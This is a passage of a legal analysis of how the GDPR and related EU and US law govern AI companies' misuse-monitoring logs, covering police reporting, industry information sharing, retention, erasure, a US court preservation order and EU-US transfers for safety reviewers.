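The GDPR probably wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from calling the police in June 2025 if the killer had lived in Lyon. Recital 50 refers to possible crimes and threats, and doesn't require them to be imminent. The company would still have had to weigh the report against her rights and send only what the police needed, and it would have needed an exception under Article 9 to include any remarks about her mental health. A reviewer with a serious and documented concern could have met those conditions.

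It is less clear whether OpenAI would have been obliged to report. If saved chats count as hosting, Article 18 required a report once the company suspected that a crime threatening life or safety was likely. That is a lower bar than OpenAI's old criteria, which required "credible and imminent planning". A reviewer who thought an attack was likely but saw no sign of a date would have had to report it under Article 18, but not under those criteria. However, violent talk alone doesn't make a crime likely, and the reviewers may have thought they had nothing more. The German duty would be less likely to apply, because it requires credible knowledge of an actual plan.

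A hosting service can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover under the Digital Services Act for failing to report, and up to 4% under the GDPR for reporting too readily. If chatbots turn out not to be hosting services, only the GDPR fine would apply, so a cautious lawyer would have a reason to advise against reporting in doubtful cases.

Reporting every user who writes violent content could send the police mostly reports about harmless people, as some invented figures show. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts with violent content in a year, and ten of the users will go on to attack someone. If the company reports them all, the police get 999 reports about harmless people for every one about an attacker. If a stricter test cuts the total to 500 reports, including six of the attackers, the ratio falls to about 82 to one, but four attackers go unreported. Each wrong report could bring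 armed police to the door of someone who was writing a crime novel or going through a bad week. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figures, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI's new criteria are better than the old ones. The new criteria would have led to a report in this case, but OpenAI was judging them with this case in mind.

### May laboratories warn each other?

A banned user can open an account with a competitor the same afternoon. The Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days relied on each company seeing only its own part of the attack. Sharing information would help, but the legal rules differ greatly depending on what the companies share.

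Descriptions of techniques are the easiest information to share. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This information concerns attacks and models, and a company can describe a new jailbreak without naming whoever used it. The agreement doesn't create a shared list of banned customers. Similarly, online platforms in the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos without the details of the users who posted them.

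Lantern, a programme run by the technology industry's child-safety coalition, goes further by letting members exchange email addresses and usernames linked to accounts that broke their rules on child sexual exploitation. A company that receives this information must investigate for itself before acting. Lantern covers only child sexual exploitation, so companies can't use it to warn each other about ransomware or biological weapons.

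Technical indicators, such as the IP address of an attacker's server, fall in between. They can be personal data, but the EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, encourages companies to exchange them, which strengthens the case for sharing them on the basis of legitimate interests. An IP address used in a recent attack is also useful to other companies and doesn't name anyone as a suspect.

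A message that a named person was banned for building malware is much riskier. It is probably data about an offence under Article 10, and the company that sends it can't easily argue that it is protecting itself, because the beneficiary is a competitor. Hashing the email address, which turns it into a fixed string of characters, doesn't solve the problem. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court accepted that pseudonymised data may not be personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone, but the company sends the hash so that a laboratory with the same customer can compute the same hash and find the match.

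A mistake would also do more damage. A security tester wrongly banned by OpenAI alone can move to Claude, but if five companies act on the same mistaken flag, she may lose access to every leading model at once without knowing which company made the error.

Dutch banks show how companies can share such warnings lawfully. They run a common register of people involved in fraud, under a protocol and a licence from the data protection authority. A bank that checks a new customer learns only whether there is a match, and has to ask its own fraud department to find out more. Rules govern how strong the evidence must be and how long an entry may last, and people can challenge their entries. AI companies could build a similar register for the worst cases, such as repeated attacks on hospitals. They would need a human to confirm each entry, and in most EU countries would first need a law or a regulator's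 permission. OpenAI's privacy policy reserves the right to share data with "industry peers", but that clause can't replace the required law or permission.

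## How long may safety logs be kept, and what else may they be used for?

A company may keep a safety log only for as long as it needs the log to deal with misuse, and may reuse it only for purposes compatible with that purpose. These rules, called storage limitation and purpose limitation, apply even if the company created the log lawfully.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained both rules in a case involving the Hungarian internet provider Digi. In April 2018, after a server failed, Digi copied data on about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the problem but forgot to delete the copy, which stayed in place for nearly 18 months, until an "ethical hacker" accessed data on about 322,000 people and told the company. Hungary's data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints (about €248,000), and Digi challenged the fine in court.

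In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the CJEU largely accepted Digi's copying of customer data, because customers could expect Digi to use their data to repair a fault in the customer database. But the storage limitation principle didn't allow Digi to keep the copy once it had finished the tests and repairs. Digi's explanation that it had overlooked the copy made no difference.

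### The compatibility test

A company must identify its purposes by the time it collects the data, and state them clearly. If it later wants to use the data for something else, Article 6(4) of the GDPR generally requires it to consider five factors:

- Any link between the two purposes. Training a misuse classifier helps to detect misuse, but choosing which features to build next does not.
- The context, especially the company's relationship with the person. Someone who has switched off model training has good reason to expect that the company won't train on their chats.
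- The nature of the data. Reuse is harder to justify for health data and suspected crimes, and flagged chats contain a lot of both.
- The possible consequences for the person, such as exposure of a private conversation.
- Safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

According to the CJEU, these factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes. A company does not have to apply the test if the person consents, or if an EU or national law authorises the reuse for an aim such as preventing crime. Under Recital 50, a compatible reuse needs no separate lawful basis, although the limits on sensitive and criminal data still apply.

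A company can avoid much of the test by naming many purposes from the start. Anthropic's consumer privacy policy, in ConductAtlas's copy, lists preventing abuse, improving the services, conducting research and training models. If Anthropic collects a chat for all of these purposes, using it for any of them isn't a change of purpose, though each use must still be necessary and have a lawful basis. The test matters most when the company still has the text only for safety reasons, as with deleted chats or the traffic Anthropic stores under its 30-day rule.

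### Which reuses pass?

There doesn't seem to be a ruling that applies Article 6(4) to a chatbot's safety logs. The most likely results are:

| Reuse | Likely result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a misuse classifier on flagged chats | Compatible | Adding chats that nobody flagged |
| Training the main model despite an opt-out | Barred for general improvement, doubtful for teaching it to refuse attacks | The user's permission |
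| Safety research | Compatible if it studies misuse | A very loose definition of "safety" |
| Product analytics | Barred for the text of chats, compatible for overall statistics | Groups so small that the statistics identify someone |
| Evidence in lawsuits | Compatible in a dispute with the user, doubtful in other people's disputes | An order under EU or national law |

Training a misuse classifier on flagged chats resembles Digi's repairs, because it serves the purpose the company collected those chats for. Anthropic also separates the chats from user IDs before training, which counts as a safeguard even though Anthropic can reverse the separation. But a classifier needs harmless examples as well as harmful ones. Taking the harmless ones from the private chats of people who had opted out would be hard to justify, because the company could use chats from people who had agreed or write its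 own examples.

Anthropic uses flagged chats for training even if the user has opted out. Its June 2024 privacy policy allowed it to use these chats to improve its ability to "detect and enforce our Usage Policy", including by training models for its safety team. The July 2026 version, in ConductAtlas's copy, also lets Anthropic use them to "advance AI safety research" and describes all these uses as "model improvement". Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* still gives the narrower purpose of enforcement. A user who read only the privacy policy might reasonably think a flagged chat could help train Claude itself.

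The exception also affects people who have done nothing wrong. If a company's classifier mistakes a novelist's murder scene for a threat, the company can train on the scene even though the novelist opted out. A company could avoid this by training on a flagged chat only if a reviewer has confirmed the flag, and using mistaken flags only to correct the classifier that made them. OpenAI's European policy makes training on a user's content depend on the user's setting or feedback, and mentions no exception for flagged chats.

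Training the main model on safety logs is much harder to defend. Making Claude better at writing or coding has little to do with detecting misuse, and the public model might repeat something from a private chat. Teaching Claude to recognise and refuse a new jailbreak is closer to the original purpose, but the company could often write new examples of the technique instead of using the attacker's conversation.

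Article 5 of the GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible with the purpose the data was collected for, if the company applies suitable safeguards. The recitals count privately funded research as scientific, so a company's study of how criminals divide up their requests would probably qualify. The company would have trouble showing that it needed safety logs to study whether lonely people become attached to Claude, even if the study was good science. Ordinary product testing doesn't count as scientific research, even when a research team does it.

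Product analytics can use totals, such as the share of requests that a classifier blocks in each country. Reading safety logs to find out what programmers want from the next model would be incompatible with the logs' purpose, and using them for advertising would be worse. OpenAI uses past chats to personalise adverts for users of its free and cheapest paid plans who consent. That consent shouldn't extend to a chat that the user has deleted and OpenAI has kept only to investigate abuse, and OpenAI's policy doesn't describe using such chats for adverts.

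A company can use a log to defend itself if a banned user sues over the ban. Using a log in a dispute between other people is more difficult. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* summarises a Swedish case in which a party had to produce a staff register that existed for tax checks. The CJEU accepted that national law could allow this new use, but only if it was necessary and proportionate. The same reasoning does not cover an American court order, because Article 6(4) refers only to EU and member state law.

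### 30 days, two years and seven years

The storage limitation principle doesn't set a fixed number of days. Under the *Digi* ruling, the company must be able to show that it still needs the data, and storage that was lawful at first can become unlawful once that need ends.

If a company needs a full log at all, it can defend keeping it for 30 days to link related requests, because none of the attacks whose length Anthropic reported lasted more than about a month.

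Anthropic's two-year limit for flagged text is easiest to defend for confirmed, serious misuse. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter eight months before the attack, and anyone reviewing that decision would need the messages. Keeping text for two years could also help a company recognise an attacker who returns with a new account.

But once a reviewer has cleared the woman in Lyon, the company no longer needs her chat to investigate her. It might keep the chat briefly to correct the classifier, but two years would be hard to justify. Anthropic's limit is "up to" two years, so it may delete some chats sooner, but its retention page doesn't mention doing so for mistaken flags.

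Longer retention also means that even a small category of data can grow large. If a million users each send ten prompts a day and classifiers flag 1% of them, two years of flagged text would contain 73 million prompts, about a quarter as many as a 30-day log of all prompts. Seven years of scores for flagged prompts would cover about 255 million.

The seven-year period is the hardest to defend. Old scores could reveal a repeat offender, but classifiers change, so a score from 2026 may mean little in 2033. The company may also want records that outlast possible lawsuits, since people in Ireland generally have six years to sue over a contract, but a score without its text is poor evidence of what anyone did. A short record of the reason for a confirmed ban would be more useful. To measure how often a classifier fires, the company could keep totals that aren't linked to accounts.

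The GDPR allows a company to tell users how it decides how long to keep their data instead of stating a fixed period. OpenAI does this for banned content and accounts, listing factors such as the purpose and sensitivity of the data. In practice, it would still need an end point for keeping the data.

The CJEU objected to unlimited storage in a case that privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta. In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), it held that data minimisation prevents a company from targeting advertising with all the data it has "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type". Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CJEU rules that principle of minimization limits the personal data* quotes a passage calling unlimited storage for that purpose a "disproportionate interference" with users' rights.

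The ruling concerned advertising, and preventing cyberattacks is a much better reason to store data, so it doesn't set a maximum period for keeping safety logs. It does make it harder to defend one long period for every kind of misuse, because a spammer's prompts and a bomb-maker's don't need to be kept for the same length of time.

Copies of logs also need their own time limits. Under *Digi*, moving data into a new database is further processing, so the original log's retention period doesn't carry over to a classifier's training set. Anthropic may keep de-identified chats in its training systems for up to five years if users have agreed. Its retention page gives no separate period for copies of flagged chats that the company uses to train safety models.

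### What telecoms cases can and can't settle

*Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention* (Berthélémy and Lund, 2026) traces the European case law on whether governments may make phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications. In 2014 the CJEU annulled the EU's Data Retention Directive, which had required companies to keep such records. The court later allowed general retention in response to genuine threats to national security, and more limited retention, such as of IP addresses, to fight crime.

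The Court has consistently treated storage as an intrusion, even if nobody looks at the data. Applying this reasoning to AI companies would weaken the argument that a 30-day log is harmless because staff can't open unflagged chats. Restricting access would still be a useful safeguard, but the company would have to justify the storage separately.

The most recent case is unusually close to misuse monitoring because it concerns a 2022 Belgian law on keeping data to combat fraud, malicious use of networks and security breaches. On 3 September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed a more permissive rule, according to the CJEU's press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). It would let governments require general retention of traffic and location data if companies used technical barriers to keep the different categories completely separate for the whole retention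 period, so that nobody could combine them to piece together a person's private life.

Szpunar still thought the Belgian law should fail because it covered too much data without requiring real separation and, in some circumstances, let companies decide what to keep and extend the retention period themselves. The judges have not yet ruled.

Berthélémy and Lund, who work for the digital rights groups EDRi and IT-Pol Denmark, want the CJEU to reject Szpunar's proposal. Szpunar argued that the existing rules force companies to keep several overlapping sets of records, which increases the risk of a breach. They reply that the Court caused this problem by gradually adding exceptions, and that Szpunar would solve it by lowering privacy standards. They also note that retention for national security has become permanent in practice in France and Denmark, although the Court probably meant it as an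 exception. That makes their concern about a new exception reasonable, though Szpunar's conditions were strict enough for him to reject the Belgian law.

The comparison is limited because the telecoms rulings concern laws that make network operators keep data, often for the police, whereas an AI company usually decides for itself to keep a safety log to stop misuse of its own product. The GDPR governs that decision. People can also switch chatbots more easily than they can live without a phone. But telecoms records mostly show who contacted whom, when and where, while a chat log contains the conversation itself. The rulings therefore don't ban a 30-day safety log, but a data protection authority could borrow some of their reasoning about proportionality.

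Szpunar's separation rule would be difficult for a safety team to follow. A provider could keep chats, names and IP addresses in different systems, and use a random code to link one user's requests. But to ban an attacker, the provider would need to link the code back to an account, and the rule would prevent that for as long as the provider kept the data. Anthropic separates flagged chats from user IDs, but this wouldn't satisfy the rule either because the separation is reversible.

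### Can a user have a safety log erased?

Under Article 17, a person can ask a company to erase their data if the company no longer needs it, processed it unlawfully, or has no overriding reason to keep processing it after the person objects. The right covers a classifier's score for a chat as well as the chat itself.

Article 17's exceptions include duties under EU or national law, legal claims, and research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair, but there is no general exception for safety. To refuse an erasure request, a company will usually have to show that it still needs the data and has compelling reasons to override the person's objection. That would be easy if the person had used Claude to attack a hospital, but much harder if the request came from the woman in Lyon after a reviewer had cleared her.

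According to ConductAtlas's copy of its July 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to answer Europeans' requests within a month, or within three months if they are complex. A log kept for 30 days could therefore be deleted before Anthropic has to answer, so the right matters more for flagged chats and scores, which are kept longer.

The clerk whose emails appeared in the Lyon prompt has the same right. If she used it, the provider might have to search other people's conversations for her name, which would intrude on their privacy.

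Deleting a chat also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Anthropic leaves deleted chats out of future training, but they remain in models already trained and in training runs under way. OpenAI's promise to delete data within 30 days excludes content it has de-identified and used for training with the user's permission. The GDPR right to erasure would apply anyway if OpenAI could still identify the person.

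### The order that stopped OpenAI deleting chats

The New York Times and other publishers wanted OpenAI's chat logs as possible evidence in their copyright lawsuit. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if privacy laws required deletion.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API traffic. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI kept the chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations.

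OpenAI soon asked Wang to reconsider, but she refused because it was too early to decide whether the order was proportionate, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. On 26 June District Judge Sidney Stein also declined to lift the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he reasoned some users might want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

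The order covered Europeans for more than four months. OpenAI's June list of unaffected customers didn't mention them. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York exempted them only on 9 October, in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which ended the duty to preserve new data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for logs of requests from the EEA, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. That exception would have been unnecessary if OpenAI had been deleting European chats as usual.

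The exemption depended on where the request came from. If the woman in Lyon had used ChatGPT on a trip to New York that summer, the exemption wouldn't have covered those chats. It also didn't cover accounts linked to more than 80 website domains that the publishers had listed, including Spanish and British domains. OpenAI had to keep preserving those accounts' logs "irrespective of originating location".

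On 22 October OpenAI confirmed that it no longer had to keep conversations from Europe. Neither its statement nor the court's order gives a date by which OpenAI would delete the ones it had saved.

OpenAI also avoided saying directly whether the order violated the GDPR, replying that it had to follow the law and that the publishers' demand didn't meet its privacy standards. It could have relied on its legitimate interest in obeying the court, and on the exception to erasure for legal claims. But it would have been hard to show that a copyright case needed every deleted European chat, especially since the publishers later agreed to give most of them up. No European authority seems to have published a decision on the question.

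The publishers also wanted conversations from before the preservation order. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) objected to a demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that these were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, and that OpenAI would comply with an order to produce them while it appealed. The October exemption applied only to the data OpenAI had set aside under the preservation order, so it didn't by itself keep European chats out of the sample.

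## May safety teams in the United States see European logs?

For now, safety teams in the United States may see European logs if their employer uses one of the GDPR's legal tools for sending personal data abroad. The easiest is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework (DPF), a 2023 EU decision that allows transfers to certified US companies. The Court of Justice struck down both its predecessors, and opponents are trying to overturn it too.

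### Why storing logs in Europe isn't enough

The transfer rules still apply when a provider keeps its logs in Europe but lets a separate American company read them. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021* (2023), a company covered by the GDPR makes a transfer when it gives a separate controller or processor outside the EEA access to personal data. Remote access counts even if the data only appear on a screen, according to JD Supra's *Updated EU Data Transfers Guidance*. Companies in the same group can be separate for this purpose, according to JD Supra's *The Interplay Between GDPR’s Article 3*. So if an Irish company stores the Lyon conversation in Frankfurt and a reviewer at its American parent opens it in San Francisco, the Irish company has made a transfer.

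This limits the value of data residency, a provider's promise to store a customer's data in a particular region. A customer who wants to know whether Americans can read its prompts has to ask both where the servers are and who has access. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can also demand data that a US company controls, wherever the company stores it.

When people send their own data directly to a foreign company, the EDPB doesn't treat that as a transfer. OpenAI gained a lead regulator when it moved to an Irish controller in 2024. The drawback is that its American staff now see European chats through a transfer from Dublin.

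A Dublin employee who opens the log on a business trip to California makes no transfer, because she works for the company that already holds the data. If a provider put its Californian specialists on the Irish payroll to avoid a transfer, it would still be responsible for the risks of handling the data in California, including access by the US government. A regulator would probably also ask whether anything other than the specialists' employer had changed.

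### What the Court objected to

If the European Commission declares that a country protects personal data adequately, companies can send data there without further permission. The Commission has made three such declarations for the United States. The European Court of Justice annulled the first, Safe Harbor, in *Schrems I* (2015), and the second, Privacy Shield, in *Schrems II* (2020). In both cases US surveillance fell short of EU standards on privacy and redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

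The test is whether the other country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. In *Schrems II*, the United States failed it for two reasons. The first was the scope of surveillance, especially under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets intelligence agencies compel US communications companies to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures once a year but not each target. The Court of Justice found that Section 702 set no real limits on surveillance of foreigners, so the surveillance could go beyond what was strictly necessary.

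The second reason was that Europeans had no tribunal to complain to. Privacy Shield had given them an ombudsperson in the US State Department, but the Court didn't accept this as a substitute because the ombudsperson reported to the Secretary of State and couldn't give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

President Biden responded in 2022 with Executive Order 14086. It requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, and it set up a Data Protection Review Court, which is part of the Justice Department rather than the judiciary. The Commission relied on both changes when it approved the DPF in July 2023.

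### Which transfer tools can a provider use?

A US company joins the DPF by certifying that it will follow the framework's privacy principles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks this promise. More than 3,700 organisations had joined by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Membership permits only the transfer of logs to the United States, so the provider still needs a lawful basis for the log and a good reason for the reviewer to open it.

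A provider can instead use standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms approved by the Commission. The American company promises to protect the data, to tell the European company about government demands where it lawfully can, and to challenge demands that appear unlawful. But a contract between two companies can't bind the National Security Agency. *Schrems II* therefore requires the European company to assess whether US law lets the American company keep these promises, and to add safeguards or stop the transfer if it doesn't. A corporate group can also ask regulators to approve binding corporate rules, which require the same assessment.

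These assessments became easier after 2022. The EDPB has said that the protections in Biden's order cover European data sent to the United States under any of the tools. The clauses are therefore a less independent backup to the DPF than they appear, because a court ruling that the order is inadequate would undermine both.

Article 49 of the GDPR contains exceptions for particular situations, and none of them suits a safety team's daily work:

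- Users can explicitly consent after a warning about the risks, but attackers would refuse.
- A transfer can be necessary for a contract with the user, such as when a travel agent books a hotel in Chicago. Reviewing someone's prompts for misuse is hard to describe as a service to them.
- The public interest exception requires an interest recognised in EU or national law, and the legal claims exception requires an actual claim.
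- The vital interests exception, like the one for health data, applies only if the person can't consent.
- As a last resort, a company can cite its own "compelling legitimate interests". The transfer can't be repetitive and can concern only a limited number of people. The company must also inform the regulator and the user, which could warn an attacker.

A provider might use the last exception for one grave case, but it couldn't run a nightly review queue on it.

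### Will the Data Privacy Framework survive?

The DPF survived its first court challenge in September 2025, when the EU's General Court dismissed the entire case. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, had asked the court to annul the framework. The court required "substantially equivalent" protection, not identical rules, according to Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic Data Transfers* (2025).

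Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. According to the notice of his appeal, *Case C-703/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), the General Court was satisfied with the safeguards for the Data Protection Review Court's independence, even though an executive order created that body, not an act of Congress. It also held that US agencies don't need independent approval before collecting data in bulk, as long as a court can review the collection afterwards. Latombe disputes both points and objects to the president's power to secretly add new objectives for bulk collection.

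The appeal is still pending. In *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (November 2025), Nash called the framework politically fragile and pointed out that the Court of Justice had never tested it.

A bigger problem arose on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove FTC commissioners at will. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected them. President Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, although a 1914 law allowed their removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two, sued over her dismissal.

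EU treaty law requires independent supervision of data protection, and the GDPR requires the Commission to check for an independent authority when it assesses another country. The Commission had relied on the FTC as that authority and had cited the limits on removing FTC members. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* counted 259 references to the FTC in the 2023 decision.

The next day, noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), a letter to the Commission, called for an orderly repeal of the framework with transition periods. It argued that the EU treaties now require something the US constitution forbids, so ordinary negotiation could not fix the problem. It also argued that the ruling destroys the independence of the Data Protection Review Court.

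The argument about the FTC is stronger than the one about the Review Court. IAPP's *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*, a contributed opinion piece, disputes that the ruling applies to that court. One reason, which Max Noll gives in Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026), is that the Supreme Court was dealing with limits Congress had placed on the president, and limits the executive places on itself raise a different question. Noll suggests that a president could use a similar order to restore the FTC's independence in matters involving European data.

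That fix would depend heavily on trust. Noll also notes that Trump has removed the Democratic members of the relevant intelligence oversight bodies, and those members say this violated the order meant to protect them.

On 31 July the EDPB asked the Commission to assess whether the ruling affects the framework, in a letter from its chair to the responsible commissioner (Talus (2026), in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). The Board didn't call for repeal, but its members are the regulators who would have to enforce the rules if the framework ended.

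Officials on both sides defended the framework at a conference in November, as Duball reported. Alex Greenstein, who runs it at the US Department of Commerce, saw no "practical impact" because the FTC could still enforce companies' promises. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the matter was under "ongoing assessment". She said the ruling mainly concerned the framework's commercial side, not government access to data, and didn't affect the other transfer tools.

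Greenstein's answer doesn't address the EDPB's concern. The FTC still has its powers, but its commissioners might not use them against a company that the president favoured, knowing that the president could dismiss them the next day. Klingvall's distinction is more useful, because it suggests that standard clauses could survive even if the framework were struck down over the FTC's independence. The law firm Wilson Sonsini is less sure. Companies have generally assumed in their transfer assessments that the FTC is independent, and may now have to revise those assessments, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *SCOTUS Ruling Calls into Question EU-U.S. Personal Data Flows* (2026).

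The same firm thinks the Commission is unlikely to withdraw the framework in the current political climate, so its future probably depends on the courts. Latombe's appeal may not settle the FTC question, because the General Court judged the framework on the facts of 2023 and an appeal covers only points of law. According to PPC Land's *EDPB puts EU-US data pact in doubt*, noyb had said it would file its own case within weeks if the Commission did nothing. In August Schrems said his lawyers were drafting it, but by 19 November he hadn't filed. *Schrems II* spent more than two years at the Court of Justice, so the framework could stay in place for a long time while a new case is heard.

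### What can US intelligence agencies collect now?

Section 702, the law at the centre of *Schrems II*, expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. Orders issued before then stay in force until they run out, and companies must still obey them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The surveillance court reportedly gave its latest one-year approval in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

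Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) covers companies that provide online storage or processing to the public, which probably includes chatbot providers. US intelligence officials estimated that they had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Very few chatbot users would be among them. But US intelligence is most likely to target the same people a safety team most wants to investigate, such as foreign spies and hackers.

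Supporters want to renew the law before the new Congress takes office, possibly by adding it to the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). As of 18 November, nobody had decided whether the bill would include the renewal. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics want agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages. That reform would protect only Americans, so it would not help the woman in Lyon.

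If Congress does not renew Section 702, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target after March, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This would address part of the Court's objection in *Schrems II*. However, two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order. The Court also criticised surveillance outside Section 702, including the interception of data in transit to the United States, which does not depend on renewal of that section.

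### What have unlawful transfers cost?

In May 2023, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR fine for a data transfer. After *Schrems II*, Meta had kept sending Facebook users' data to the United States under standard clauses, and the DPC found that its extra safeguards didn't make up for the weaknesses in US law. The DPC also refused to let Meta rely on Article 49 for systematic, large-scale transfers. It hadn't originally proposed a fine, but other national authorities objected and the EDPB required one. Meta appealed. The DPC had given it five months to stop the transfers, and the DPF took effect before that period ended.

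The TikTok case is closer to a safety team's situation because it concerned remote access. TikTok stored European users' data in the United States and Singapore, but staff in China could open it (BreakingNews.ie, *Tiktok Given Permission To Challenge €530M Fine Over Transfer Of Personal Data*). In April 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for failing to tell users about them properly (Simmons & Simmons, *International data transfers*, 2026). TikTok had also used standard clauses. It lost because it "failed to demonstrate" essentially equivalent protection (McCann FitzGerald, *DPC Annual Report 2025*), and the DPC didn't have to prove that the Chinese government had read anyone's data.

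TikTok appealed on 11 grounds, and Ireland's High Court rejected most of them in June 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision*. The court upheld the findings against TikTok and left the fine in place, but told the DPC to reconsider its order suspending the transfers (The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*).

The United States has an adequacy decision and China doesn't, so an AI company that uses the DPF today is in a much better position than TikTok was. Without the DPF, the company would have to make the same kind of case to the same regulator.

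### What would happen if the Court annulled the framework?

The Court gave companies no grace period when it annulled Privacy Shield in 2020. If it annulled the DPF the same way, a provider with no other transfer tool would have to cut off its American reviewers' access to European logs that day. noyb warned of a "compliance cliff". *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (Zivkovic, Aleksiev and Holmstrand, 2026) advises companies that use the DPF to review their fallback arrangements. For most, that would mean signing standard clauses in advance.

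The clauses' usefulness would depend on why the Court had annulled the framework. If it did so because the FTC lacked independence, the provider would have a good argument for continuing the transfers. Under the clauses, the American company accepts the authority of a European regulator, so the provider depends less on the FTC. The provider would have to update its transfer assessment, but its reviewers could probably keep working.

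If the framework were invalidated because of US surveillance, the clauses would have the same weakness, and the provider would be in roughly the same position as Meta after *Schrems II*. In guidance from that period, the EDPB accepted encryption as a safeguard for stored data if the keys stay in Europe. It found no effective technical safeguard for cases where someone in the other country has to read the data in plain text, as a reviewer does.

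The guidance does let a company continue transferring data if it can document that it has no reason to think the problematic surveillance law will be applied to that data in practice. A provider might be able to document this for conversations flagged for fake invoices, but it would have much more trouble doing so for those flagged for state espionage.

If a provider answers European prompts on American servers, an annulment would threaten the service itself as well as the safety reviews. The provider would have to move computing capacity to Europe, and moving the reviewers' expertise might take longer.

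### A flagged conversation at 2:10 in the morning

Suppose a classifier flags a conversation at 2:10 on a Wednesday morning in Lyon. The user is asking how to change a named water company's pump settings without setting off an alarm. The user could be an attacker, or a consultant the company hired to test its defences. The provider's only expert on industrial control systems works in San Francisco, where it is 5:10 on Tuesday afternoon.

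Under standard contractual clauses, the expert could open the whole conversation within minutes. No other option gives a faster expert judgment, and the legal risk is low while the EU-US Data Privacy Framework remains in force.

A European team would avoid the transfer, but if it works office hours in Dublin, starting at nine, nobody reads the conversation for 7 hours and 50 minutes. At a steady rate, the ShinyHunters affiliate that stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours would have taken roughly 480 of them in that time.

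A night shift would solve the delay but not the lack of expertise. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least four full-time employees, or five allowing for holidays and illness. A provider that wanted separate experts on hacking, biology, chemistry and violent threats on duty at all times would need about 20. The largest companies could afford that, but they might not find enough qualified people.

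The provider could also send the expert pseudonymised excerpts. Software in Europe would replace the company's name with "water company A" and the user's with a random code, and the key would stay in Dublin. Under the Court's *EDPS v SRB* ruling, the excerpts might not be personal data for the expert if she had no realistic way to identify anyone. That argument fails if her colleagues in San Francisco can look up the code. She would also lose some useful evidence, such as whether the user's IP address belongs to a security firm, but a European colleague could tell her that without naming the firm.

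Finally, the provider could leave the decision to software. An automatic block would stop an attacker immediately but could also lock out a consultant in the middle of an authorised test. If the software did nothing, the attacker could carry on.

| Option | Delay before a person reads it | Expertise lost | If the DPF fell over surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text to San Francisco under standard clauses | Minutes | None | Probably unlawful |
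| European team, office hours | Nearly 8 hours | Considerable, unless the team has its own expert | No transfer |
| European team, day and night | Minutes | The same | No transfer |
| Pseudonymised excerpts to San Francisco | Minutes, or longer if someone checks them first | Some context | Probably lawful if nobody in the US can identify the user |
| No human review | Nobody reads it | All human judgment | No transfer |
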